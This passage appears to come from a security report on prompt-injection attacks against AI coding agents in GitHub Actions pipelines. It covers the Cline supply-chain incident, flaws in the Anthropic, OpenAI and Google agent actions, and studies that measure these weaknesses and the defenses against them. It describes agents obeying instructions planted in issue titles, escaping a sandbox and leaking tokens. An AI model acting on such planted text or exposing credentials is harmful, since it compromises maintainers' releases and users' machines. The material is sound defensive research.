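| Nightly release job | Tokens for npm, VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX | The tokens also worked for production releases |

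Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But the approval only controlled Cline's own workflow, and anyone with a publishing token could send a release to the registry from their own computer without running it. The production workflow was also better protected than the nightly one because it didn't read from the cache, but the nightly workflow's tokens were just as powerful.

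### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. He emailed a Cline developer on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18, and emailed the security address again on February 7. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

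That fix was quick and only involved a deletion, which suggests that Cline's problem was with reading reports. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

Cline also began replacing its credentials that day. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's token page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear in that view. Trying to log in with the old token would have been a more reliable check.

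The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed it on. On February 11, Cline replied that it had revoked every earlier token. It had also audited all releases from December 21 to February 9, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that it hadn't authorised. The audit could rule out earlier misuse, but it couldn't show whether a thief still had a working token.

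Some accounts date the discovery of the mistake to February 11. One is *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, by the security company grith, which adds that Cline then replaced the credentials again. But Cline told Khan after the attack that it had deleted the wrong token on February 9, leaving the exposed one active, and that someone used it on February 17. Cline then revoked the exposed token.

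### Did the attacker strike before the disclosure?

Cline deleted the vulnerable workflow on February 9, so by February 17 there was no triage agent left to attack, only a token that still worked. The most common account, in which the attacker read Khan's article and used it, therefore can't be right as written. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

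The security researcher Michael Bargury found evidence in GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, of a prompt injection twelve days before Khan published. Bargury (2026) reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that an account named glthub-actions opened an issue with the injection in its title at 03:51 UTC on January 28. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and gave it a harmless title. It kept opening and closing test issues until January 31.

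Khan's observations fit this date. He had been checking Cline's public build records since his report, and he saw the nightly release fail in an unusual way several times between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched a trace left by a cache-poisoning tool he had released as open-source research. The theft therefore probably happened in late January or early February, before the disclosure, and the thief used the npm token about two weeks later. Snyk lists the suspicious failures in its timeline but doesn't revise its opening account to match.

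Khan had reported the flaw privately, but his test copy of Cline's repository was public, so anyone could read the test issues he had created there on January 2. The malicious title closely resembled them, so Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity. Khan confirmed that the copy had been public. In an update reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stresses that he did not conduct overt tests on Cline's real repository.

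The attacker may already have been looking for such workflows. A day before the malicious issue, the same account had tried script injection through a branch name on a test repository belonging to New Relic, a software monitoring company. Bargury takes this as a sign that the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards.

It is less certain that this person also published the bad release. In the article, Bargury expresses high confidence in a single explanation of the whole attack, from the issue to the release. The investigation log, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), lists high confidence that the account glthub-actions wrote the malicious issue, medium confidence that it learned of the flaw from Khan's test copy, and low confidence that it published the release, because no direct evidence connects the account to the release.

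The log's separate ratings are the better guide. Bargury investigated with an AI agent, and an early draft rated it moderately likely that Khan himself ran the attacker's account. The draft changed after Khan denied this. The article also refers to a compromise of the New Relic repository, but mbgsec records no sign that the attempt there succeeded.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
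| An issue title could make the triage agent run a stranger's code | Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline's post-mortem | Confirmed |
| An outsider sent Cline such a title on January 28 | GH Archive | Confirmed |
| Claude followed that title on Cline's own runner | The later nightly failures, and Khan's test results | Inferred |
| Someone poisoned the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly release | Inferred, with strong support |
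| The npm token leaked from the nightly job | The job held the token, and no other route is known | Inferred |
| Someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's account and npm's records | Confirmed |
| The author of the malicious issue published version 2.3.0 | Similar timing and methods only | Unproven |

The steps in the middle of the attack, where the attacker moved from one job to the other, are inferred. Cline's post-mortem describes them as something an attacker could have done, and Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but doesn't claim to have proved it. A different route seems unlikely, because it would mean that the attacker sent Cline a prompt injection and someone disturbed the nightly release days later without the two events being connected.

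### What version 2.3.0 did

The unauthorized release, version 2.3.0, was published at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), it differed from version 2.2.3 only in its package settings, which made npm install OpenClaw as well. It did not affect Cline's code editor extensions. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later, so the bad version was the latest release for about eight hours.

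StepSecurity's monitoring had flagged the release within 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the release stood out because a user account had published it. Cline's earlier releases came from GitHub Actions and carried signed records linking each package to its source code, but this one had no such record.

OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Likhith considers it dangerous to install on someone's machine, since it can run permanently in the background with access to credentials. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the release never installed or started that background service, and compared the attack to a prank. Plate's assessment fits the known effects better, since the advisory rates the severity as low and Cline reported no evidence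 that the release had exposed user data.

The usual figure of 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith, and grith's headline presents it as 4,000 compromised machines. Downloads don't equal compromised machines, because automated systems also download packages and one machine can download a package several times. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, so the unauthorised release was downloaded at roughly the package's normal rate. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

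The low rating applies to what the attacker chose to install, but with the same npm token they could have shipped malware that stole passwords. If they also had the extension store tokens, as the anonymous email partly claimed, then until Cline replaced them the attacker could have sent code to editors that update Cline automatically.

### Which single changes would have broken the chain

Keeping Claude Code Action's default setting would have stopped the attack at the first step, because an outsider's issue would not have started the agent. But it would also have left most new issues unanswered. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with its issue labeler.

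Removing the shell and editing tools would have meant giving up much less. Khan recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. A stranger might still have influenced what Claude wrote in a reply, but couldn't have used Claude to run code on the runner, which the attack on the cache required.

Cline could also have stopped the nightly release from using the cache, without changing the agent. The attacker might still have taken the Anthropic API key, but could not have reached the publishing tokens by this route. Each nightly build would have taken a few minutes longer. GitHub later addressed the same weakness by limiting cache writes.

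Cline could have limited the damage by publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with a token that worked only for that package. The attacker then couldn't have used the stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0, but people who installed nightly versions would still have been at risk.

Even after the theft, Cline could also have stopped the release by revoking the right token or by setting npm to refuse publishing tokens altogether. It had already set up trusted publishing through OIDC, but Plate infers from npm's records that it still allowed publishing with tokens. The records show that a nightly build of version 2.2.3 had gone through trusted publishing, and Likhith reports the same of all earlier legitimate releases, so grith is wrong to say that Cline wasn't using it. grith also writes that adopting trusted publishing would have prevented the attack, but that is true only if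 the maintainers also block tokens.

Even with tokens blocked, an attacker's code running inside the nightly job could have requested a short-lived credential. But the attacker would have had to publish during a nightly run, before Cline cleaned up its workflows on February 9, and a token stolen in early February would have been useless on February 17.

Snyk also advises projects never to paste an issue's title into a prompt, and Wang and colleagues suggest something similar. Both remedies are weaker than the others, because Claude would still have had to read the title.

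Some of Cline's users could have avoided the release without Cline's help. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects npm packages less than two days old, and it would have blocked version 2.3.0, which was available for only eight hours. Users could also have rejected that version because it lacked the usual signed record of its origin. Plate points out that few people can check for these records by hand, since a typical project depends indirectly on hundreds or thousands of packages, and suggests that package managers should do it for them.

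### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI workflows for issues and pull requests instead of repairing them. It told Khan that any future version would have stricter limits on privileges and on access to secrets. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle release credentials.

According to the advisory, npm publishing now goes through OIDC. Given npm's records, removing long-lived tokens is the important part of that change. The removal is among the measures grith lists from Cline's post-mortem, along with a required check after every credential replacement, outside audits of the build pipelines, and work on a formal process, with deadlines, for handling vulnerability reports. Cline's website now has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page that directs researchers to a reporting program.

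## Can a flaw in a vendor's own repository reach everyone who uses its agent?

The attack on Cline reached its users because Cline ran an agent on its own repository. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also run agents on theirs, and far more projects depend on those repositories. In 2026, researchers described ways a stranger could use an issue to reach the code or release process of all three vendors. They tested most of the later steps only on copies, and no one has reported an attack that used any of these methods against the vendors' users.

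### How a vendor's code gets into other projects

A workflow file names the vendor's repository and a version, such as `anthropics/claude-code-action@v1`, and the runner downloads that code when the job starts. `v1` is a tag, a label that the vendor moves to newer code with each release. Someone who gains write access to the vendor's repository can usually move the tag too. Every workflow that names the tag then runs the new code, even though nothing in the workflow's own repository has changed.

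The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that thousands of projects use Anthropic's action. That fits the code search by Isbarov and colleagues.

An attacker who controlled the action would no longer need prompt injection. The malicious code would run as an ordinary program in each project's job, with access to that job's tokens and secrets, which normally include an API key for the model. The check on who may start the agent is also part of the action, so the attacker could delete it.

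Actions also depend on one another. Palo Alto Networks' *The GitHub Actions Worm* explains that an action can run other actions as steps, and that the pipeline that builds and tests it can use others. A compromise can therefore spread from one action to the next.

### Anthropic's action trusted every bot

By default, Claude Code Action runs only for people with write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the code enforcing this rule mistakenly let every GitHub App through without checking the app's permissions. A GitHub App is an automated account that a program uses to act on GitHub. Anyone can create one, and it can open issues on public repositories that never installed it. Trusting apps probably seemed reasonable because maintainers choose which ones to install.

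The flaw alone could not compromise every repository that used the action. When someone called Claude by mentioning it in a comment, the action also checked that the account belonged to a human. It skipped this second check only in agent mode, in which the workflow supplies the prompt and Claude starts automatically. RyotaK, of the security company GMO Flatt Security, therefore goes too far in writing that the flaw could compromise any repository using the action. The Hacker News (2026) refers more carefully to "vulnerable public repositories".

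Once the agent had started, the attacker still had to get Claude to reveal the credentials that a job uses to request an identity token. Anthropic's server exchanges a workflow's identity token for a Claude GitHub App token, which can write to the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The limits that maintainers set on the workflow token don't apply to the app's token. The workflow file that Anthropic's setup creates gives the workflow token only read access to the code, so a maintainer who checked the file might have concluded that the agent couldn't change anything.

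Anthropic ran a similar agent-mode workflow on the action's own repository, so an outsider could have used an issue there to change the code that other projects download. RyotaK's article shows a test commit made through the flaw, but describes poisoning Anthropic's action only as something an attacker could have done.

RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on January 16 by requiring a human account in agent mode too. The next day, RyotaK reported a separate weakness in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. The example let anyone start the agent and gave the agent a token that could edit issues, and the action published a public summary of each run. An attacker who got the token from a summary could have rewritten an issue after a maintainer handed it to Claude, and so reached the more powerful app token.

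Anthropic's warning about the open setting suggested that issue labeling was an acceptable use. RyotaK disagrees because even a labeling job has access to an Anthropic API key and a token that can change other people's issues.

This second problem took much longer to fix, with several rounds of changes and new bypasses between February and April. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, added the cutoff for late edits, and added the filter that keeps secrets from Claude's commands. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale, and paid $4,800.

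RyotaK has reported about 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and advises against opening the action to strangers at all.

According to a note at the top of the article, attackers had exploited "variants of the misconfiguration issues" before publication. The note concerns the open setting, not the mistake about apps, and the only example in the article's timeline is Cline. RyotaK uses the date of the February release for that attack, but the malicious issue reached Cline on January 28, eleven days after Anthropic received the report about its example.

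### How close Depi came to the Codex package

Developers get Codex mainly as an npm package, which has millions of downloads a month. In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi described an attack that starts with a GitHub issue and reaches that package, in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026). They started from OpenAI's issue labeler, which Wang and colleagues had also reported. Depi's scanner had flagged the workflow, and some Depi customers had asked about the warning because they assumed it was a false alarm.

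Their doubt was understandable, since the worst outcome apparent from the workflow file was a wrong label. Depi's tests found a more serious one, and the most detailed account is a Russian news report, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026). The model followed the instructions in an issue and ran commands that the sandbox did not contain. The researchers obtained the workflow token and a second token that the runner uses for its own services. The runner held both tokens, although neither was in the agent's environment.

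The rest of the attack path resembled the one at Cline, with a poisoned cache leading to a more privileged build job. The final stage also needed a maintainer to react to something the attacker had planted. OpenAI uses trusted publishing for Codex, so the attacker would have needed a short-lived credential instead of a stored npm token.

According to Antipov, Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not confirm that it could release a malicious version of Codex. The published evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Worty and Madder's statement that they were able "to gain control over the publishing pipeline". The test also used a sandbox mode that lets the agent write to its working folder, while OpenAI's public workflow used a stricter, read-only mode, so it is uncertain whether the escape would have worked on the real labeler.

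The cache stage is doubtful too, because GitHub now limits cache writes. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (June 26, 2026), the limit applies to workflows that people without write permission can trigger, which would include a labeler that runs whenever someone opens an issue. The two researchers had worked together for six months when they published, so they may have found the route before or after the change. Antipov concludes that the cache attack depends on the particular workflow's permissions.

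OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent in the labeler with a request to a model that has no tools for running commands. A stranger's issue may still receive the wrong label, but the model can no longer act on the runner. OpenAI also agreed to let Depi publish and had paid $1,000 by mid-November, with the final amount still under review. Antipov found no published CVE or severity score for the attack and no evidence that anyone had infected the package, so Codex users had nothing to update.

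### The Gemini CLI flaw rated 10.0

Google's most serious flaw was in the agent program itself, so an attacker could reach other projects' pipelines without first breaking into Google's repository. Google published an advisory on April 24, 2026, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which covers two flaws that researchers at different companies found.

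Elad Meged of Novee Security found the Gemini CLI flaw that let commands run before the agent's sandbox started. In a pipeline, where no one is present to approve anything, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded its configuration from there. If the job had checked out a stranger's pull request, Gemini CLI loaded configuration that the stranger had written. Novee's report, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes, describes commands running "directly on the host system".

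The configuration was more dangerous than a stranger's instruction file, which a model may refuse. It took effect without any decision by the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

Google's fix makes maintainers mark a folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads configuration from it. This broke workflows that relied on the old behavior. According to the advisory, maintainers whose workflows handle strangers' content should review Google's hardening guidance before marking the folder as trusted. A maintainer who skips the review and trusts the folder just to get the workflow running again could bring back the original exposure.

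The flaw had no CVE number when Google disclosed it. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537, the number used in coverage of the Black Hat conference in August. OffSeq's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* reports no known attacks using it.

The other flaw in the advisory was that Gemini CLI ignored the details of a project's list of permitted commands in the mode that approves every tool request automatically. Google's own issue-sorting workflows used that mode. Lisichkin, who found this flaw at Pillar Security, attributes the score of 10.0 to it in *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026), but the advisory gives a single score for both flaws.

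### From Google's issues to its code and cloud

Pillar demonstrated part of its attack on Google's live repository for Draco, a library for compressing 3D graphics. An issue there led the agent to post its Gemini API key and identity credentials publicly. The researchers immediately blanked the issue and told Google, which deleted it. They found the same workflow in Gemini CLI's repository and at least eight others.

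In Gemini CLI's repository, the maintainers had deliberately withheld the workflow token from the agent's step, but the checkout step had left a copy on disk, as it had in the Codex workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested. The token couldn't change the code, but it could start other workflows. One of those had write access to the code and would run whatever version the caller chose, so an attacker who stole the token could have used that workflow to change the main branch.

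Lisichkin's team carried out this whole attack on copies of the two workflows, after loosening the agent's system prompt. The test shows how much a hijacked agent could reach, but not how easily someone could hijack the original agent through an issue. The Draco leak is better evidence of that because it happened on Google's own runner.

Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on April 17, the day after the first report, and released the corrected program a week later. By June the protection had failed again. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, found that the new version enforced the list of permitted commands only if a workflow used the current name for that setting. Google's own workflows still used an older name, which the program ignored, so the agent could run any command.

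The workflow token was no longer on disk, because Google had changed the checkout step. But the runner held a file that let the job log in to Google Cloud, and the account behind it could impersonate other accounts in the same cloud project, including one with broad editing rights. Lisichkin showed that this route worked, again using a copy with a loosened prompt. Google made the main fixes within six days of the June 11 report and said the exposed project was a sandbox set aside for sorting issues.

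The risk may have been greater for other organizations. The excessive permission came from a setup script that Google distributed with its action and recommended for connecting workflows to Google Cloud. Google has since narrowed the permission in the script, but an organization that ran the old version presumably keeps the broad permission until someone removes it. Lisichkin doesn't estimate how many organizations this affects.

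| Finding | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action's trust in apps (RyotaK) | A test commit | Malicious code in Anthropic's action | None, though someone exploited the related open setting at Cline |
| Codex issue labeler (Worty and Madder) | Commands and token theft in a test environment | An escape from OpenAI's stricter sandbox, or a malicious release | None |
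| Gemini CLI's trust in folders (Novee) | Commands outside the sandbox | Harm to a particular project | None |
| Gemini CLI's ignored command list (Lisichkin, April) | A credential leak on Draco, and changes to the main branch of a copy | Changes to Google's real code | None |
| Gemini CLI's outdated setting (Lisichkin, June) | Cloud access from a copied workflow | Access from Google's live workflow | None |

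Novee's Black Hat research also covered all three vendors. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, which were running default configurations. These weaknesses are hard to blame on maintainers who misunderstood the product, because the companies that built the agents had also misjudged what a job containing a stranger's text could access.

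### What pinning protects and what it delays

Pinning an action to an exact commit protects a project if someone hijacks the action. The commit's hash is calculated from its contents, so an attacker can't substitute different code under the same hash. RyotaK writes that a poisoned Claude Code Action would have compromised every repository using it. However, a project pinned to an earlier commit would have kept running the old code.

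OpenAI has been harmed by failing to pin a dependency. According to *Pin GitHub Actions Deps to Avoid Axios Supply Chain Attacks*, a summary of the incident, a North Korean attacker compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript library, on March 31, 2026. OpenAI's workflow for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version, which exposed the signing certificate. The summary attributes the exposure to a movable tag and the lack of a minimum age for new packages. No user data was lost. The breach did not involve an AI agent, but it shows that malicious code from a dependency can reach a vendor's release pipeline.

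Pinning also kept Anthropic's January fix out of pinned projects until someone upgraded them, and their maintainers had little warning. RyotaK's article appeared four and a half months after the fix. A comment in the corrected code describes the new check as a way to prevent bot-triggered loops, so a maintainer who read the change could easily have missed that it closed a security hole.

A pinned action can also bring in code that isn't pinned. It may call another action by a movable tag or download a program each time it runs. Google's action installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so projects that had pinned the action but not the CLI version could receive the corrected CLI in April without doing anything. A malicious release of Gemini CLI would have reached them in the same way.

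Requiring packages to reach a minimum age before installation is a compromise between taking every update immediately and staying on one version indefinitely. A two-day delay would have kept out Cline's unauthorized release, and it holds back a security fix for two days instead of months. The delay helps only if someone notices the malicious release before the delay ends.

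## How common are these weaknesses in public repositories?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported running their taint analysis tool on 13,392 public workflows that use an AI action, from 10,792 repositories. The tool flagged 519. The researchers reviewed each one by hand, dismissed 23 as false alarms and judged the other 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of those scanned. Of these flaws, 343 were previously unknown, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

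The researchers judged exploitability by reviewing each workflow, so the label doesn't establish that a particular model would follow a particular instruction.

In 429 of the 496 cases (86.5%), the outsider's text came from an issue's title or body. Pull request titles and descriptions were a source in 50 cases, comments and reviews in 24, and branch names or commit details in 18. Some workflows read more than one of these. Issues are probably the most common source because a workflow that sorts or summarizes new issues is only useful if it runs for outsiders.

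The 3.7% figure probably understates how many agents a stranger can influence. The tool misses agents that fetch an issue's text themselves, and it doesn't cover instruction files.

### A second count with a different denominator

In a separate study, also from May 2026, Fendley and colleagues counted 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568 GitHub workflows. That is also 3.7%, but the match is a coincidence. Their dataset covers workflows of every kind in recently active repositories, and most of those workflows presumably don't use AI, whereas every workflow in Wang and colleagues' smaller dataset uses an AI action. Wang and colleagues' 496 cases are only 0.6% of the 78,477 workflow files in the repositories they studied.

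The definitions differ as well. The larger count can include runs that a maintainer starts after a stranger has supplied the text, while Wang and colleagues treat a maintainer's approval as a guard. But they include workflows whose model has no tools and only returns text for a script to use. It therefore makes no sense to add the two counts or use one to check the other.

### One action behind most of the cases

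Most of the 496 cases don't involve an agent. In 419 cases (84.5%), a later script acts on the model's answer, which is the prompt-to-script path. In 103 cases, the outsider's text goes to an agent with tools, and 26 cases have both problems. GitHub's `actions/ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply, accounts for 393 cases (79.2%).

The paper also counts how many workflows use each popular action, so readers can estimate how often each one appears in an exploitable workflow.

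| Action | Workflows found | Exploitable cases | Approximate share | Built-in control over who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's `actions/ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two Anthropic actions are the most useful comparison because both run Claude Code but only one checks who started it. The check probably explains much of the gap between 9% and 0.2%, but it may not explain all of it, because the scan misses any text that Claude Code Action fetches itself.

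Copied templates explain part of the concentration in `actions/ai-inference`. Of the workflows the tool flagged, 93 were copies of GitHub's issue-summary template that lacked its February correction. That is less than a quarter of the cases involving the action, so the mistake must also be common in other workflows. The paper doesn't explain why it counts only 31 exploitable cases for the Gemini CLI Action when more than 100 workflows had adopted Google's flawed example or a close variant.

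### How serious are they?

A typical case is milder than the attack on Cline. In GitHub's old template, the job's token couldn't change the code, and the job had no publishing credentials.

Wang and colleagues classify the cases by the kind of operation an outsider could influence. Of these, 391 could write to GitHub, such as by adding a label or comment, 307 could run a shell command or tool, and 81 could write files. They don't report which secrets each job held or how many cases could have affected a release, so the count doesn't distinguish a workflow that might mislabel an issue from one that might leak a valuable key.

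A flaw can also be more serious than it looks from the workflow file, as it was in Cline's triage job and in OpenAI's issue labeler, which is one of the 496 cases. GitHub limited cache writes in June, which should have made the 307 cases involving commands or tools less dangerous than when the study came out.

Many of the affected projects are also obscure. The researchers prioritized reporting new cases in repositories that had at least one star, which GitHub users give to projects they like, or at least one successful workflow run. Only 187 of the 343 new cases qualified. The other 156 were evidently in repositories that had neither, so many of those workflows may never have worked.

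### Who adds the guards

The tool found a path from an outsider's text to a sensitive operation in 881 workflows. It then discarded 362 of them (41.1%) because a guard blocked outsiders.

The action itself supplied a guard in 335 of the protected workflows. Workflow authors had added their own guard, such as a condition on the sender's role, in only 56, and 29 of those also had the action's guard. Without the actions' own guards, another 306 workflows would have been open to strangers, and the tool would have flagged 825 instead of 519.

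A few vendors' design decisions protect far more projects than maintainers' own precautions do. Only 21 of 1,033 AI actions offer any control over who can start them, and only two of those, Claude Code Action and the Codex Action, are among the ten most widely used. Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should build in such checks and turn them on by default. Their figures support this, though maintainers who want an agent to answer strangers will still turn the checks off, as Cline and OpenAI did.

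Some guards may also be weaker than they appear, because maintainers can allow particular bots to start an agent. A common choice is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* warns that an outsider can sometimes trigger Dependabot and so get past a check that trusts it. In a quick search, Wiz found this exception in several projects with more than 1,000 stars. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of their 362 protected workflows trust a bot.

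### What scanners catch

Wang and colleagues compared their tool, TaintAWI, with four others. Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's rules for OpenGrep look for risky patterns in workflows that use AI. Argus and GitHub's CodeQL are general taint analyzers, and the researchers specified for both which inputs of each action serve as prompts.

| Tool | Workflows flagged | Exploitable cases found, of 496 | Share of the 103 prompt-to-agent cases |
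|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |

The third column makes the other tools look worse than they are. None of them follows the model's answer into a later script, so none could find cases with only the prompt-to-script flaw. The researchers left that ability out of Argus and CodeQL because it was their own tool's main contribution. The four tools found between 64% and 76% of the prompt-to-agent cases.

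TaintAWI's perfect score is also an artifact of the test. The 496 cases are the ones that TaintAWI reported and the researchers then confirmed, so it could not have missed any of them. To look for flaws it had missed, the researchers checked 400 reports that TaintAWI had not made, 100 from each of the other tools, and found 13 real flaws.

Together, the four tools made roughly 5,700 reports that TaintAWI didn't, although many probably concern the same workflows. If about 3% of those reports are correct, TaintAWI missed between several dozen and 200 cases. That estimate leaves out any flaw that all five tools missed.

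In the same sample, the other tools created unnecessary work for maintainers, since about 97% of their extra reports were not exploitable by the researchers' definition. Some of TaintAWI's advantage comes from checking for guards. Without that step, it would have flagged 881 workflows. When the researchers turned off its tracking of data between steps and jobs, it found only 89 of the 496 cases.

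This kind of scanning is fast. TaintAWI analyzed all 13,392 workflows in just over 12 minutes on a large server, and half took less than a hundredth of a second each.

General workflow scanners are still useful for related weaknesses, such as excessive permissions and unpinned actions, but a project may need more than one. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine of them on 2,722 workflows from organizations such as Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. They grouped the scanners' 83 rules into ten common weaknesses and found that no scanner covered all ten. Scanners that looked for the same weakness also differed considerably in accuracy on 54 workflows that the researchers had labeled by hand. They therefore recommend combining scanners that complement each other.

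That comparison can't show how well current scanners detect prompt injection. It used scanner versions from June 2025 or earlier, about six months before Aikido's PromptPwnd disclosure. It also left out Argus, which hadn't been updated in more than two years, and CodeQL, which the researchers couldn't run on their own machines.

The security company Trail of Bits publishes an auditing guide called Agentic Actions Auditor, which Wang and colleagues cited but didn't test. It covers how an outsider's text can reach the prompt, including through environment variables. It also covers sandbox settings, tool permissions and lists of permitted users, which affect how much damage a successful injection can do. It applies only to GitHub and doesn't test how a model behaves.

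### What happened when researchers told maintainers

Of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers withheld the technical details from these projects and asked the maintainers to set up a private channel or a security policy. They formally reported the other 85 cases.

They had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the cases and accepted three more as valid. The paper lists the other two, at OpenAI and Google, as acknowledged, though it notes that Google had updated its example workflow.

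Maintainers responded in 14% of the prioritized cases. If every response came from a project that received a formal report, the rate for those projects was 31%, but the paper doesn't break the responses down that way. It also doesn't report how much time the maintainers had to reply, so some may have responded since.

Most maintainers who replied also acted, which suggests that the repairs weren't the main obstacle. Seven of the 26 cases were in files with the same name as GitHub's summary template, and a corrected version of that template already existed. A private reporting channel doesn't guarantee an answer. Cline had one, and Khan still waited 39 days.

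The 23 repositories whose maintainers responded have more than 130,000 stars between them, but over half of those belong to OpenAI's Codex, and 11 have fewer than 20 stars each. Two of the fixed flaws have CVE numbers, one in the medical imaging tool nnU-Net and one in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models.

### Exploitable and exploited

Wang and colleagues don't report an attack on any of their 496 cases. An exploitable workflow may escape harm because nobody attacks it, the model refuses, or the run fails for an unrelated reason. The researchers acknowledge that missing secrets and repository policies can also stop an attack that looks possible from the workflow file.

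There is much less public evidence of real attacks on pipeline agents than of weaknesses in them. Cline is the clearest case in which an attack probably led to an unauthorized release. Microsoft also saw attempts in public repositories. In one, an agent added hidden code to a documentation page, but the code could have harmed visitors only after a merge.

Attempted attacks can far outnumber successful ones, as in a campaign that Radware reported in October, although it targeted shells instead of models. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes The Register's account of it. Someone posted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. Radware found evidence in two cases that the commands ran, and couldn't tell whether they had altered any code.

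Some attacks on agents may also have gone unnoticed. Bargury could identify the malicious issue at Cline only because GH Archive had kept its original title.

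## Which limits on triggers, permissions and tools work, and what do they cost?

In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, combining modest limits on an agent's credentials, tools and files stopped every attempt to steal a credential, but not every attempt to manipulate a review. Only configurations that did not run the agent for outsiders stopped all the attacks.

### What GitInject measured

GitInject tested nine of its eleven attacks against seven defensive configurations, five times each. All nine arrive in a pull request. Four try to steal a credential, four try to make the reviewer miss a planted flaw, and one runs up the owner's bill. GitInject also ran five ordinary review tasks, such as checking a security fix or noticing outdated documentation, to see what each defense broke.

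| Defense | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Checkout doesn't store the token | 6 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini API key, the billing attack |
| Shorter list of tools | 5 | 4 | Four manipulated reviews, the billing attack |
| No Markdown files in the checkout | 3 | 4 | Both attacks through the description, the billing attack |
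| Those three measures combined | 2 | 4 | One manipulated review, the billing attack |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Nothing |
| Three measures plus trusted authors | 0 | 3 | Nothing |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything |

For projects that want automatic review of outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the three measures that cause little disruption to ordinary tasks. Shortening the tool list and removing Markdown files each broke one ordinary task. The combination also broke only one, so both measures probably broke the same task.

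Every attack in the set came from someone outside the trusted list, so a filter on authors was bound to reduce successful attacks to zero. The filter would not stop a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged. The loss of one task also understates the effect on a project that gets most of its pull requests from strangers, because all of those contributors would lose automatic review.

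All nine attacks still worked when the agent was stopped from merging code, because it could still post a stolen credential or a misleading review. A misleading review can do more harm if GitHub's settings let workflows approve pull requests. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that approvals from workflows used to count toward a project's required approvals. GitHub added a setting to block these approvals in 2022, but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

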